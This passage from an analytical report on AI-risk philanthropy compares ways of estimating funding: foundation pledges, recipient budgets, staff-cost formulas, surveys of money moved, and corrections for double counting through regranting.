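The first was a November 2023 pledge by ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Packard and Open Society. They aimed to protect democracy and rights from AI, use AI for the public good, empower workers, make AI companies and models more transparent and accountable, and support international rules. The announcements gave the sum as $200 million or more but described it differently. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* says the ten are "collectively contributing" the money. MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* says they "are already investing" it, and Open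 Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says they "have $200 million invested in this field".

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed the sum among new grant awards, but two of the three foundations' pages suggest that much of the money was already in use. None of the three pages lists the years the money covers. Adding $200 million to a 2023 total would probably be wrong, even if all the work counted as AI risk.

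Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, followed in October 2025. Six of its members had also joined the 2023 pledge. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year commitment, averaging $100 million a year, with five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The examples given for security, the priority that sounds closest to AI risk, are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending. Members make "aligned" grants from their own budgets, and a pooled fund makes others.

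The first grants suggest that only a minority of the money would fit a narrow definition of AI risk. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists eight aligned grants. The closest fits are $2 million for the AI Now Institute's work on national security and $1 million for New America's work on AI and geopolitics. They make up 30% of the money, and neither description mentions catastrophic harm. Other grants support research on AI's economic effects, journalism, and a forum on AI and social science.

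The pooled fund's first awards seem further from AI risk. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports $8 million in grants and $10 million for an open call. The grants include $3 million for a program to give communities a say in how AI is used, partly through libraries, and $500,000 for a project on art, technology and memory.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gives at a similar scale on its own. It reported $73.5 million for 2024 (*Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose*, 2024) and $75.8 million across 149 grants for 2025 (*As the World Races to Accelerate AI*). Most of this supports uses of AI, such as assessing HIV patients' risk in Nigeria or forecasting renewable energy in India. Some grants don't mention AI, including $250,000 to Oxfam in 2024 for humanitarian aid in Gaza and the West Bank.

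Three of the 2025 grants, about 2% of the year's giving, are much closer to AI risk. The Institute for Security and Technology received $400,000 to evaluate and reduce risks from large language models, the Munich Security Conference received $250,000 for work on "AI-induced global security risks", and the Council on Foreign Relations received $1 million for tools to help policymakers look ahead. The focus areas in the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* wouldn't help to find them, because even projects built on AI have labels such as "Climate" and "Solidarity".

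The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in grants to 208 American community organisations in December 2025. The fund has AI in its name, but the grants are unrestricted, so recipients can spend the money on anything. Manifund counted no AI safety grants from the OpenAI Foundation that year, which seems right.

People who want to count this kind of work can argue that AI could cause severe harm even while humans control it. It could help a government suppress opposition permanently, or concentrate wealth and power so heavily that elections stop mattering. Work to protect democracy might therefore reduce catastrophic risk directly. The methods also overlap with those of AI safety. Ford includes interpretability and international rules among the 2023 priorities, and both are standard subjects of AI safety grants. A government that learns to audit hiring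 software may also be better prepared to audit a dangerous model. *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, Omidyar Network's announcement of the 2023 pledge, refers to "both current and extreme harms", so at least one member had severe harm in mind.

The argument against counting these grants is that most of them would make just as much sense if AI could never cause a catastrophe. Protecting artists from copying, or tenants from biased screening software, may be valuable without making a disaster less likely. Both coalitions also fund beneficial uses of AI, which aren't risk reduction under any definition. A total that includes journalism and AI lessons in schools would also mislead a donor who wants to know whether anyone is working on loss of control.

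The case against counting whole programs is stronger when the total is meant to measure work on severe or catastrophic harm. Individual grants within those programs can still qualify, as the McGovern examples show. A separate line for work on AI and society would let readers with a broader definition add the rest.

Adding an average year of Humanity AI funding and all of McGovern's 2025 giving would raise Manifund's 2025 total from $566 million to about $742 million, or by 31%. Counting only 30% of Humanity AI's money and 2% of McGovern's would add about $32 million, or 6%. Even that is probably too high, given what the pooled fund has supported so far.

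## Estimates from recipients' budgets and surveys

Analysts can also add up what organisations working on AI risk spend on it. This method doesn't depend on funders' tags, and it counts a multi-year award when the recipient spends the money. But few recipients publish how much of their budget goes to AI risk, so analysts have to guess many of these figures. Another way to avoid tags is to survey organisations that raise or direct donations about how much they moved.

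### The Centre for Effective Altruism's 2017 study

An early estimate based on budgets comes from Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a study published by the Centre for Effective Altruism, or CEA. He counted organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His method had five steps:

1. **List the projects.** He included those that described themselves as focused on AI safety and those that people in the field pointed out to him. He left out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science, even where it might turn out to help.
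2. **Apportion the budgets.** If an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, he estimated the relevant share from its mix of projects.
3. **Date the money by when the work happened.** The Future of Life Institute had awarded a round of research grants in 2015. He assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.
4. **Estimate company spending.** He asked researchers how much of their time went to safety and assumed that a full-time researcher cost about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing.
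5. **Sort the work by field.** He used grant abstracts and the projects' websites.

The results, in millions of dollars, were:

| Field | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research, universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research, companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research, nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
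| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | – |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

Almost all of the 2014 money went to two organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programs, though MIRI's $1.75 million budget was still over a quarter of the total. Excluding company spending, which isn't philanthropy, lowers the total to $4.96 million for 2016 and $6.99 million for 2017.

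The third step makes a large difference to the totals for the early years. If all of the $1.22 million for university research in 2016 came from the 2015 grants, the awards that funded it totaled about $3.3 million. Counting those awards when they were made would have doubled the 2015 total, although the recipients hadn't started spending the money.

Farquhar called the 2017 forecast "a very loose guess". He hadn't asked the new research centres how fast they expected to grow, and he left out a planned centre led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. He also gave two totals, $9.09 million in the table and $10.5 million in the text. Most of the gap probably comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills. The table has no 2017 figure for it, but he assumed $1 million in his charts.

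The figures for individual fields are less reliable than the totals. According to the text, strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but the table shows growth of 61%. The 2017 figures for ethics and outreach may also be swapped, since Farquhar wrote that outreach projects remained small and the table lists $1.1 million for them. Correcting a swap would not change the total.

### What budgets count once and what they miss

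Using recipients' budgets avoids most of the double counting that occurs when money passes through several funders. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy both funded a strategy research centre at Oxford through the Future of Life Institute, so adding up all three funders' grants would count some of the money twice. Farquhar listed the centre once, as a project of its host, the Future of Humanity Institute. He warned that regranting was common enough in the field that he might have missed other cases.

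Double counting also occurs when a recipient makes grants of its own, because the same money appears in its expenses and in its grantees' budgets. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for example, pays research expenses for 26 groups and living stipends for some researchers. An analyst would have to subtract the money the initiative passes to groups already on the list, then decide how much of the rest concerns AI.

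Budget-based estimates also differ greatly from grant totals when large grants go to organisations that do mostly other work. Open Philanthropy's 2017 award to OpenAI averaged $10 million a year, about as much as Farquhar's forecast for the entire field. He thought OpenAI had at most one and a half full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, who would have cost about $450,000 a year by his method.

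These estimates mainly leave out people and projects too small to have a published budget. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the Long-Term Future Fund's median AI safety grant was $25,000, a size suited to individuals who are retraining or doing independent research. A funder's database lists these grants, but a search for organisations won't find the people who received them. Farquhar also missed researchers who did relevant work without seeing themselves as part of the AI safety field.

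Finding the organisations is harder now that there are more of them. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt to list every organisation working on AI safety, with its headcount and yearly spending. MATS Research, which runs the MATS training program, paid for the project. The author did the work over several weeks in spring 2026, almost entirely from public information, and expected MATS to publish the results later that year.

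Many of the websites the author found had a call to action and contact details but no sign of any work since. At least one of these groups may still be active, so excluding them all could also be a mistake. Spending by organisations with several causes was also hard to estimate. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, spends an estimated 10 to 25% of its funding and effort on people working on AI risk, so a $1 million budget would include between $100,000 and $250,000 for AI risk.

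Some of what a nonprofit spends doesn't come from donations. Austin Chen, a commenter on the notes, looked at the tax filings of Ought, an AI research nonprofit that turned its main product into a company called Elicit. He estimated that Ought had spent about $10 million over its lifetime and recovered $8 million by selling its Elicit shares. Ought can now spend that $8 million and has already made a large donation to another nonprofit. A total based on budgets would include this spending, even though donors gave no new money.

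### Staff numbers multiplied by cost

Companies rarely publish a budget for safety research, so McAleese estimated it from the number of staff. His formula was:

**yearly cost = safety staff × gross salary × 2**

Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30% to a salary, and the employer also pays for offices, travel and computing. McAleese checked the tax returns of two AI safety nonprofits and found that total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. He chose to multiply wages by two to estimate total expenses.

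| Company | Safety staff | Gross salary | Cost per employee | Yearly cost ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | 1.6–15 |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | 2.9–20 |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | 6.2–32 |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | 1.2–5.5 |
| Total | | | | 32 (range 19–54) |

Adding the four ranges would give about $12 million to $73 million, but the range for the total is narrower because the four teams are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. It may still be too narrow. MIRI's ratio would lower the $32 million to about $26 million, and Redwood's would raise it to $53 million. McAleese thought his estimate was probably low, since companies like OpenAI spend much more on computing than nonprofits do.

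The number of staff depends heavily on who counts as working on safety. McAleese's later headcount, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), lists 15 technical safety staff and 10 governance staff at OpenAI. Six months later, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly counted the safety staff at leading AI companies for Bloomberg. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including around 200 at OpenAI and reportedly two or three at xAI.

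Hiring can't plausibly explain most of the difference for OpenAI. According to the summary, the column doesn't define a safety role, which could include anything from alignment research to moderating what users do. At $600,000 each, 25 people would cost $15 million a year and 200 would cost $120 million. All 373 would cost $224 million, seven times McAleese's total. The higher total could reflect growth, a broader definition or, most likely, both.

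McAleese's estimate for universities is even less certain, ranging from $220,000 to $64 million. The lower figure covers only academics connected with effective altruism, and the upper one includes other academics' contributions to AI safety. Another analysis had argued that universities contributed about as much as effective altruist funders, because they do so much research on related subjects such as robustness and transparency. McAleese wanted to count only work aimed at AI safety that effective altruist funders hadn't paid for. He believed those funders supported most of the academic groups he knew of, so his best guess was about $1 million a year.

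For 2023 he added $10 million from the US National Science Foundation, half of a two-year, $20 million program. Open Philanthropy had contributed $5 million of the $20 million, so adding the program to a list of Open Philanthropy's grants would count that $5 million twice.

The estimates of $32 million for companies and $11 million for universities do not measure philanthropy. Companies pay their safety teams from revenue and investment, and McAleese estimated what those teams would cost if they were nonprofits. Much of the university money comes from governments. Adding both estimates to the roughly $80 million he found at the three main grantmakers in 2023 would raise the total by more than half, even though no donor had given more.

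Including companies can also distort estimates of growth. Farquhar noted that several researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, and that such a move could raise a researcher's cost about tenfold in his figures. The total goes up even if the researcher does the same work. A series that includes company teams therefore can't be compared with one built from grants, and an analyst with both should list company figures separately.

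Headcounts of the whole field have similar problems. In 2025, McAleese estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), with about 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated from their websites how many people worked on AI safety.

His list includes 135 people at government bodies in the UK, the EU and the US, and 110 at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It also lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Removing the smaller entry and the government and company staff leaves about 850 people. At $300,000 each, the figure McAleese assumed for Conjecture, they would cost about $255 million a year. That is less than half of the $566 million in Manifund's table for 2025.

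The two figures could both be roughly right. Manifund counts some multi-year awards in full, and grants also pay for students, course participants and independent researchers who don't appear in staff lists. But the headcount also has large errors. McAleese had counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader argued that the bigger error was an undercount, because many academics work on AI safety without belonging to an organisation that uses the term.

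People with several jobs also complicate estimates based on headcount. The MATS notes report that the same names recurred in senior positions at different organisations, often because funders had taken leadership or advisory roles at the groups they supported. Counting each person in full at each organisation would inflate the headcount, and multiplying it by an average salary would assign salaries to unpaid board members.

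### Surveys of organisations that move money

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, surveys organisations that raise or direct money for causes they consider highly effective. More than 70 such organisations moved roughly $2 billion in 2025, which Moore sorted by cause with Claude's help. The total was up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. The share for global catastrophic risks rose from about 20% to 30%, or from roughly $240 million to $600 million.

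Moore also gave separate shares for the two largest organisations, which show where the catastrophic risk money came from in 2025.

| Organisation | Money moved ($ millions) | Share for catastrophic risks | Implied amount ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| GiveWell | 490 | 0% | 0 |
| All others | 490 | 20% | 98 |
| Total | 1,980 | 30% | 598 |

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than 80% of the implied amount. The other funders moved about $340 million in 2024, 30% of it ($102 million) for catastrophic risks. Their contribution barely changed, so the whole increase seems to come from Coefficient Giving, whose amount would have risen from about $140 million to $500 million in a year. Some of that growth is surely real, but the shares are so heavily rounded that the 2024 figure could easily be off by tens of millions of dollars, and the two years'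 grants may not have been sorted in the same way.

The survey counts money as moved only if a donor gives it to one of the organisations and it goes to a recipient that an impact-focused evaluator has recommended or funded. Founders Pledge moved about $300 million in 2025, but Moore counted only $180 million. Founders Pledge reports $196 million for its high-impact recommendations. Gifts made directly to AI safety groups appear to fall outside the survey.

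Organisations can also choose which year to count money in. Giving Green, a climate organisation, received about $50 million from an anonymous donor in 2025 but reported only about $30 million for the year, because it may spread very large gifts over two years. This brings its figure closer to what it will grant each year, but some other organisations in the survey may not do the same.

Two important AI funders, Macroscopic Ventures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, didn't share figures for 2025. Moore thought the Tactical Opportunities Fund was probably still granting more than $10 million a year but couldn't confirm it. Manifund estimates $30 million for Macroscopic and $15 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Adding this $45 million would raise the $2 billion total by only 2%, but would raise the catastrophic risk money outside Coefficient Giving by almost half. Some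 of Macroscopic's grants are for other causes, so the true increase would be smaller. For Longview, which did respond, Moore's figure is about half of Manifund's.

The survey's category also includes more than AI. Sentinel Bio, which moved more than $5 million, funds biosecurity. Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks program focused in 2025 on defusing competition between the United States, Russia and China. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for AI would be about 70% of the $500 million in the table, but there is no good reason to apply that percentage to the other funders.

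Surveys can include small donors who never publish a grant record. Giving What We Can's members donated $22.7 million in 2021, about 10% of it to charities focused on the long-run future. From these figures, McAleese guessed that AI safety received about $1 million. Some of those donors give through the Long-Term Future Fund, so adding the $1 million to a total that includes the fund's grants would count some money twice.

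### Building the total from recipients upward

A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* proposed building the whole series from the recipients' side, starting with charities, projects or individual grants, which the commenter thought would be much better but very hard. The commenter argued that there is no clear line between effective altruist funders and others, since all sorts of foundations support the same charities. Most of those charities' funding might even come from grantmakers outside the data, in which case the trends in the series could be wrong.

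Someone who had compiled earlier versions of the series replied that they had looked into this, but getting the data for nearly all the relevant charities was much harder than they had imagined. They had also suggested the project to a few people, who showed little enthusiasm, probably because they thought it couldn't be done.

The proposal is more practical for AI risk alone. McAleese's two lists contain 115 entries, and the MATS project covered the field in a few weeks. American nonprofits report their total spending on their tax returns, so for many recipients the analyst only has to estimate the share spent on AI risk. But university groups don't file separate returns, and organisations outside the US follow other rules. For a group founded this year, the only evidence may be the number of people on its website.

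A recipient-based total would be especially useful for finding money from foundations that analysts don't normally check. If a research group spends $5 million in a year and the known funders' lists include only $3 million in grants to it, the other $2 million may have come from another donor, a government, sales or savings. Asking the group where the money came from would be much easier than searching every foundation's records. Analysts would still need the funders' lists of grants to individuals to include independent researchers.

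## When the same dollar is counted more than once

A total built from funders' lists can easily include the same dollar twice. Adding up recipients' budgets mostly avoids this problem. Money for AI risk often passes through several organisations before anyone spends it, and each may publish a figure. Double-counting can happen when a funder gives to a fund that makes its own grants, when an adviser and a donor report the same gift, when two databases list the same grant, or when an analyst adds an announced program to the individual grants inside it. A grant with two cause tags can also be counted twice, but only in a breakdown by cause.

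### Grants to funds that regrant

According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and granted $6.67 million. Adding the two funders' grant lists together could count the $3.1 million twice, once when Open Philanthropy gave it to the fund and again when the fund passed it on. Open Philanthropy also provided much of the fund's income in 2022, about 40% according to McAleese and about 45% according to the fund's managers.

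The amount to remove can be hard to work out. In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended at least three awards to EA Funds, the parent of the Long-Term Future Fund. Good Ventures lists one of $3.15 million, apparently from February, with $150,000 for operating expenses and the rest for regrants by the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism community. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) records another $3.37 million in May, and Good Ventures lists $5,026,513 more in December. The three awards total about $11.5 million, but the records don't show how it was split between the two funds. McAleese's $3.1 million is close to the February award. If the figure came from that award, it includes money for the EA Infrastructure Fund.

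Open Philanthropy tagged the February award as community building, so a total of grants with the AI tag doesn't include it, and subtracting $3.1 million from that total would make it too low. McAleese avoided this risk by excluding grants to the fund from his Open Philanthropy data, which does no harm if they weren't there. But an analyst who adds the capacity-building tag to include BlueDot and MATS will also include the awards to EA Funds, and then has to remove them.

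Matching schemes can also cause double counting. In mid-2023 Open Philanthropy offered to give the Long-Term Future Fund $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million. If small donors gave the $1.75 million needed to draw the full match, the fund would have had $5.25 million to grant. An estimate that added together a survey of small donors, Open Philanthropy's grants and the fund's own grants could count that money twice, as $10.5 million.

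### Gifts reported by both adviser and donor

Suppose a donor gives $5 million to a research group on Longview's advice. The donor may publish a $5 million grant, and Longview may count the same $5 million in the total it reports directing. Adding the two figures gives $10 million. This double counting is hard to spot because no money passed between the donor and Longview, so neither's records show a payment to the other.

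Longview Philanthropy reported directing more than $50 million in 2025 through its private funds, public funds and "bespoke advisory services". Gifts made through the advisory services could be counted twice, but only if the donors or another source also report them.

Advisers also fund each other. Kindora, which lists grants by American nonprofits, shows $562,000 from Founders Pledge to Longview's US arm in 2025. If Longview regranted this sum, both organisations could reasonably count it as money they moved. The stated purpose is only to "fund charitable activities", so the payment could also have covered Longview's own costs.

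That distinction matters more for Open Philanthropy's $15,961,273 grant to Longview in October 2024. The grant was for general support, so it presumably paid mostly for Longview's staff and other expenses. The money that Longview's clients gave to research groups came from somewhere else. A rule that removed every grant from one listed funder to another would therefore delete about $16 million that the total may have counted only once.

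Open Philanthropy said in its review of 2024 that its database generally left out grants it had advised other donors to make, because it didn't want to take undue credit or cause confusion with Good Ventures' grants. This makes double counting less likely when the database is combined with other donors' lists, but it also leaves out part of Open Philanthropy's work.

Surveys also need rules to prevent double counting. Moore confirmed that GiveWell's $490 million for 2025 excludes money from Coefficient Giving, so it can be added to Coefficient Giving's total. The survey also lists both Giving What We Can and EA Funds. EA Funds raises money mainly through Giving What We Can's donation system, and the published memo doesn't explain which of them is credited with those donations.

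### One grant in two databases

In the same review, Open Philanthropy described its database as "almost totally redundant" with Good Ventures' database, and was considering dropping it. For example, both databases list the December 2023 award to EA Funds as $5,026,513, with nearly identical descriptions. The February award also appears in both. Combining the databases without removing duplicates would count these two awards as $16.4 million instead of $8.2 million.

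Matching on the full description would miss some duplicates. For the February award, Good Ventures specifies the $150,000 for operating expenses, while Open Philanthropy says only that "some" of the money is. The two also describe the focus area differently. Matching on recipient, date and amount works better, although the amounts occasionally differ because one copy is out of date. Using only one of the two databases is safest.

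Trace, Manifund's larger database, draws on many such pairs. Its sources include both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn's own donations, and both the Future of Life Institute's grants and its tax returns. Trace's rough estimates and recipients' disclosures may also cover some of the same money. Neither the source list nor *Announcing Trace* explains how the database handles these overlaps, but the code is public, so an analyst could check before using the $2.8 billion total.

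### A program and the grants inside it

Open Philanthropy gave the US National Science Foundation (NSF) $5 million to regrant to research on guaranteeing the safety of machine learning systems. The money was part of the two-year, $20 million program set out in NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. Adding the three figures would give $35.9 million for a $20 million program.

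A total for philanthropy should include only the $5 million. A total for all funders should include the $20 million, or the individual awards once NSF has announced them all, and leave out Open Philanthropy's contribution. An analyst can't tell from a single award how much of it philanthropy paid, because NSF chose the projects, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures only observing the review, and grantees had to acknowledge all three as sources of support. The best an analyst could do is assume that philanthropy paid a quarter of each award, or about $2.7 million of the $10.9 million.

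Counting the individual awards also changes how the money is classified. Open Philanthropy's $5 million has the AI risk tag, but the 11 projects include work on monitoring self-driving cars and home robots, and on keeping power systems safe during rare events. Someone with a narrow definition of AI risk might count Open Philanthropy's grant because of its purpose but exclude several of the projects it helped fund.

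### A worked example

Suppose Funder A gives $40 million to research groups and $10 million to Fund B. Other donors, who don't publish their gifts, give Fund B another $10 million. Fund B then grants $18 million to research groups and keeps $2 million. There are at least three ways to add this up.

| Method | Calculation ($ millions) | Total ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Add all published grants | 40 + 10 + 18 | 68 |
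| Count at the final recipient | 40 + 18 | 58 |
| Count at the original source | 40 + 10 + 10 | 60 |

The plain sum is $10 million higher than the recipient count because it includes Funder A's gift to Fund B as well as the grants Fund B made with its money. The source count is $2 million higher than the recipient count because donors gave Fund B $2 million that it didn't pass on. The plain sum is therefore $8 million higher than the source count.

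The recipient count measures how much grant money reached research groups that year, and the source count measures how much donors gave. Which is closer to spending depends on what Fund B did with the $2 million. Assuming the research groups spent all their grants, if Fund B paid staff to evaluate AI safety projects, a broad measure of spending on AI risk would include those costs and come to $60 million. If it saved the money for next year's grants, this year's spending would be $58 million.

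The $68 million is the combined size of the grants that Funder A and Fund B awarded. It could be useful for comparing how much work their grantmakers did, but it isn't a valid total of money given or received. Each funder's figure is correct on its own. Someone applying to Fund B needs to know that it grants $18 million, whoever supplied the money.

The plain sum also depends on who publishes their gifts. If Fund B's other donors began to list theirs, the sum would rise from $68 million to $78 million without anyone giving more, while the other two totals would stay the same. More complete records can therefore make double-counting worse, and a yearly series based on plain sums could show growth even if giving hadn't increased.

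### Ways to remove repeats

An analyst can subtract the double-counted money from either Funder A's total or Fund B's. The results below assume that Fund B mixes its donors' money evenly, so half of its $18 million in grants came from Funder A.

| Repair | Calculation ($ millions) | Total ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Funder A's gift to Fund B | 40 + 18 | 58 |
| Keep the gift and add other donors' gifts to Fund B | 50 + 10 | 60 |
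| Keep the gift and add other donors' share of Fund B's grants | 50 + 9 | 59 |
| Keep the gift and delete all of Fund B's grants | 50 + 0 | 50 |

McAleese used the method in the top row, which is usually the simplest. It needs no information about Fund B's other donors, but it works only if the data include Fund B's grants. Without them, the total falls to $40 million. McAleese also mentioned significant donations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to the Long-Term Future Fund, but described removing only Open Philanthropy's. If he left the others in, he still counted some money twice in his chart. He included another overlapping program, Lightspeed Grants, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total.

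Candid applies a similar rule to its overall totals, leaving out grants to community foundations and other grantmakers. Excluding grants by type of recipient is practical for millions of grants because nobody has to trace each dollar, but it works less well for organisations that make grants alongside other work. BlueDot, for example, both regrants money and runs courses. Treating it as a grantmaker would remove the whole $25.6 million that Coefficient Giving awarded it, while treating it as an ordinary charity would count its regrants twice.

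The two versions of *Historical EA funding data* both remove duplicate grants, but they credit the shared money to different funders. Maule's 2022 version left out money that Open Philanthropy and EA Funds had directed through GiveWell, since his data already included it under those two funders. Rubens's 2025 update instead removed Open Philanthropy and EA Funds grants that also appeared in GiveWell's grant database, which leaves the money under GiveWell. Either method can give a sound total, but the figures for a single funder aren't comparable across the two versions.

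Rubens thought that Maule had removed every GiveWell grant with Open Philanthropy as a donor, which would remove too much money when a grant had several donors. One such grant is the $276 million that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell gave jointly to the Against Malaria Foundation. The same arithmetic would apply to a jointly funded grant to a large AI safety lab.

Suppose Coefficient Giving paid $200 million of that grant and GiveWell's other donors paid $76 million. If GiveWell's database lists the full $276 million and Coefficient Giving's lists $200 million, adding the two records gives $476 million. Deleting Coefficient Giving's record corrects the total to $276 million, but deleting GiveWell's leaves $200 million and omits the other donors' $76 million. But if each funder lists only its own share, the sum is already correct, and deleting either record makes the total too low.

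Rubens's criticism may not apply to Maule, who worked from GiveWell's annual reports and described excluding funds instead of whole grants. He may have subtracted only Open Philanthropy's share. His approach has a different weakness because the two sources used different years. GiveWell's reporting year began on 1 February, so the $26 million in global health grants that Open Philanthropy reported for January 2022 fell into GiveWell's 2021 figures.

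Multi-year awards cause a similar problem. Open Philanthropy once recommended $7,783,000 over two years for regranting by EA Funds. If EA Funds regranted half each year, subtracting the full award from its first-year grants would also remove about $3.9 million given by other donors, and would leave about $3.9 million double-counted in the second year. Leaving the award out of the total and counting EA Funds' grants in full avoids this.

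### Longview's two figures for 2025

Moore's survey puts the money Longview moved in 2025 at about $30 million. Manifund's bulletin uses $60 million, based on a staff member's post that put the amount at more than that. Moore's groups are broad, and one organisation listed at about $30 million had raised about $35 million, but rounding of that size can't explain the gap.

The definitions could explain the difference. Moore's rule that an evaluator must have backed the recipient probably excludes little of Longview's money, because Moore lists Longview itself as an evaluator. But the rule that only money paid to the organisation itself counts would exclude every gift that a client made directly to a research group. On this reading, about $30 million went through Longview's accounts and at least another $30 million went directly from clients to recipients.

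Longview's largest known inflow fits this explanation. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025. Donations to the fund in the last three months of 2025 and to Longview's other funds could plausibly bring the total to $30 million. The fund had paid out only $11.1 million by September, so the result also depends on whether Moore's figure measures money received or money granted.

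Moore doesn't seem to apply the rule about accounts to everyone, which is one reason for doubt. The survey credits Coefficient Giving with about $1 billion, although Good Ventures pays for most of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. The definitions are still the most likely explanation for Longview, but only a breakdown from Longview could confirm it.

The lower figure is safer to combine with lists from donors who may be Longview's clients, since it should leave out their direct gifts. The higher figure is better if those donors publish nothing. Both figures include work on nuclear weapons, which Longview funds as well as AI.

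### Overlaps in the funder bulletin

Manifund warned in its July 2026 bulletin that some money may be counted in more than one row, citing Coefficient Giving's funding of BlueDot and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's grants through Manifund. It judged that the overlap shouldn't substantially change the overall picture. The November figures allow a rough test of this. The table shows the worst case, in which every dollar granted by these funders also appears in another row.

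| Funder | 2025 ($ millions) | 2026 projection ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | 1.2 | 4 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| Subtotal | 22.2 | 108 |
| Share of the bulletin's total | 4% | 6% |
| Subtotal with Longview | 82.2 | 308 |
| Share of the bulletin's total | 15% | 17% |

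Manifund's judgement holds up for regranting. Removing the repeats would lower the 2025 total by at most 4%, and probably by less, because these funders also have donors outside the table. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, for example, shows $2.0 million granted in the 2025 cycle of its regranting program, which ran into 2026, so much of the $6 million in Manifund's row must have reached projects in other ways.

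Longview makes the worst case much larger, but its whole $60 million would be double-counted only if all the donors behind it had their own rows, which seems unlikely.

The overlaps matter more to someone studying the funders other than Coefficient Giving. Those rows total about $157 million for 2025, and the $22.2 million is 14% of that. The table can also make funding look more diverse than it is. Jaan Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also supports Coefficient Giving, are among the initial funders of Lightcone Commons. A research group with grants from all three programs could depend heavily on two people.

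BlueDot's growth as a grantmaker can also cause double counting across years. Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million award to BlueDot counts in full in 2025, while most of BlueDot's own grants fall in 2026. If BlueDot funds $11 million of grants from that award, each year's total includes the $11 million once, but the two-year total includes it twice.

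## What the databases leave out: a comparison with the largest funder's own totals

Coefficient Giving publishes both yearly totals for its AI work and lists of grants, so an analyst can compare the two. The gaps are large, and for 2024 the funder's highest figure is six times the lowest outside count. Some of the gaps cannot be explained with certainty, because the totals are not broken down by grant and their scopes rarely match the tags.

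### Five figures for 2024

All the figures in the table describe what Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave to AI work in 2024.

| Amount ($ millions) | Source and date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Barnes, October 2024 | Technical grants with the AI tag, up to late October |
| 46 | Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | Total technical AI safety giving |
| About 50 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Commitments to technical AI safety research projects |
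| 63.6 | McAleese, January 2025 | AI safety grants in the database |
| 168 | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | Technical AI safety, security and field-building |

The $28 million and the $50 million both cover technical work, so timing probably explains much of the $22 million gap. Barnes, who sorted the grants mostly by title, stopped counting in late October. Two more months at the same pace would have added about $5.6 million. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy also told him that some approved grants weren't on the website yet, and called his figure a modest underestimate. The remaining $16 million or so could come from those unlisted grants, a busy end to the year, or differences in what counted as technical, but no source shows how much came from each.

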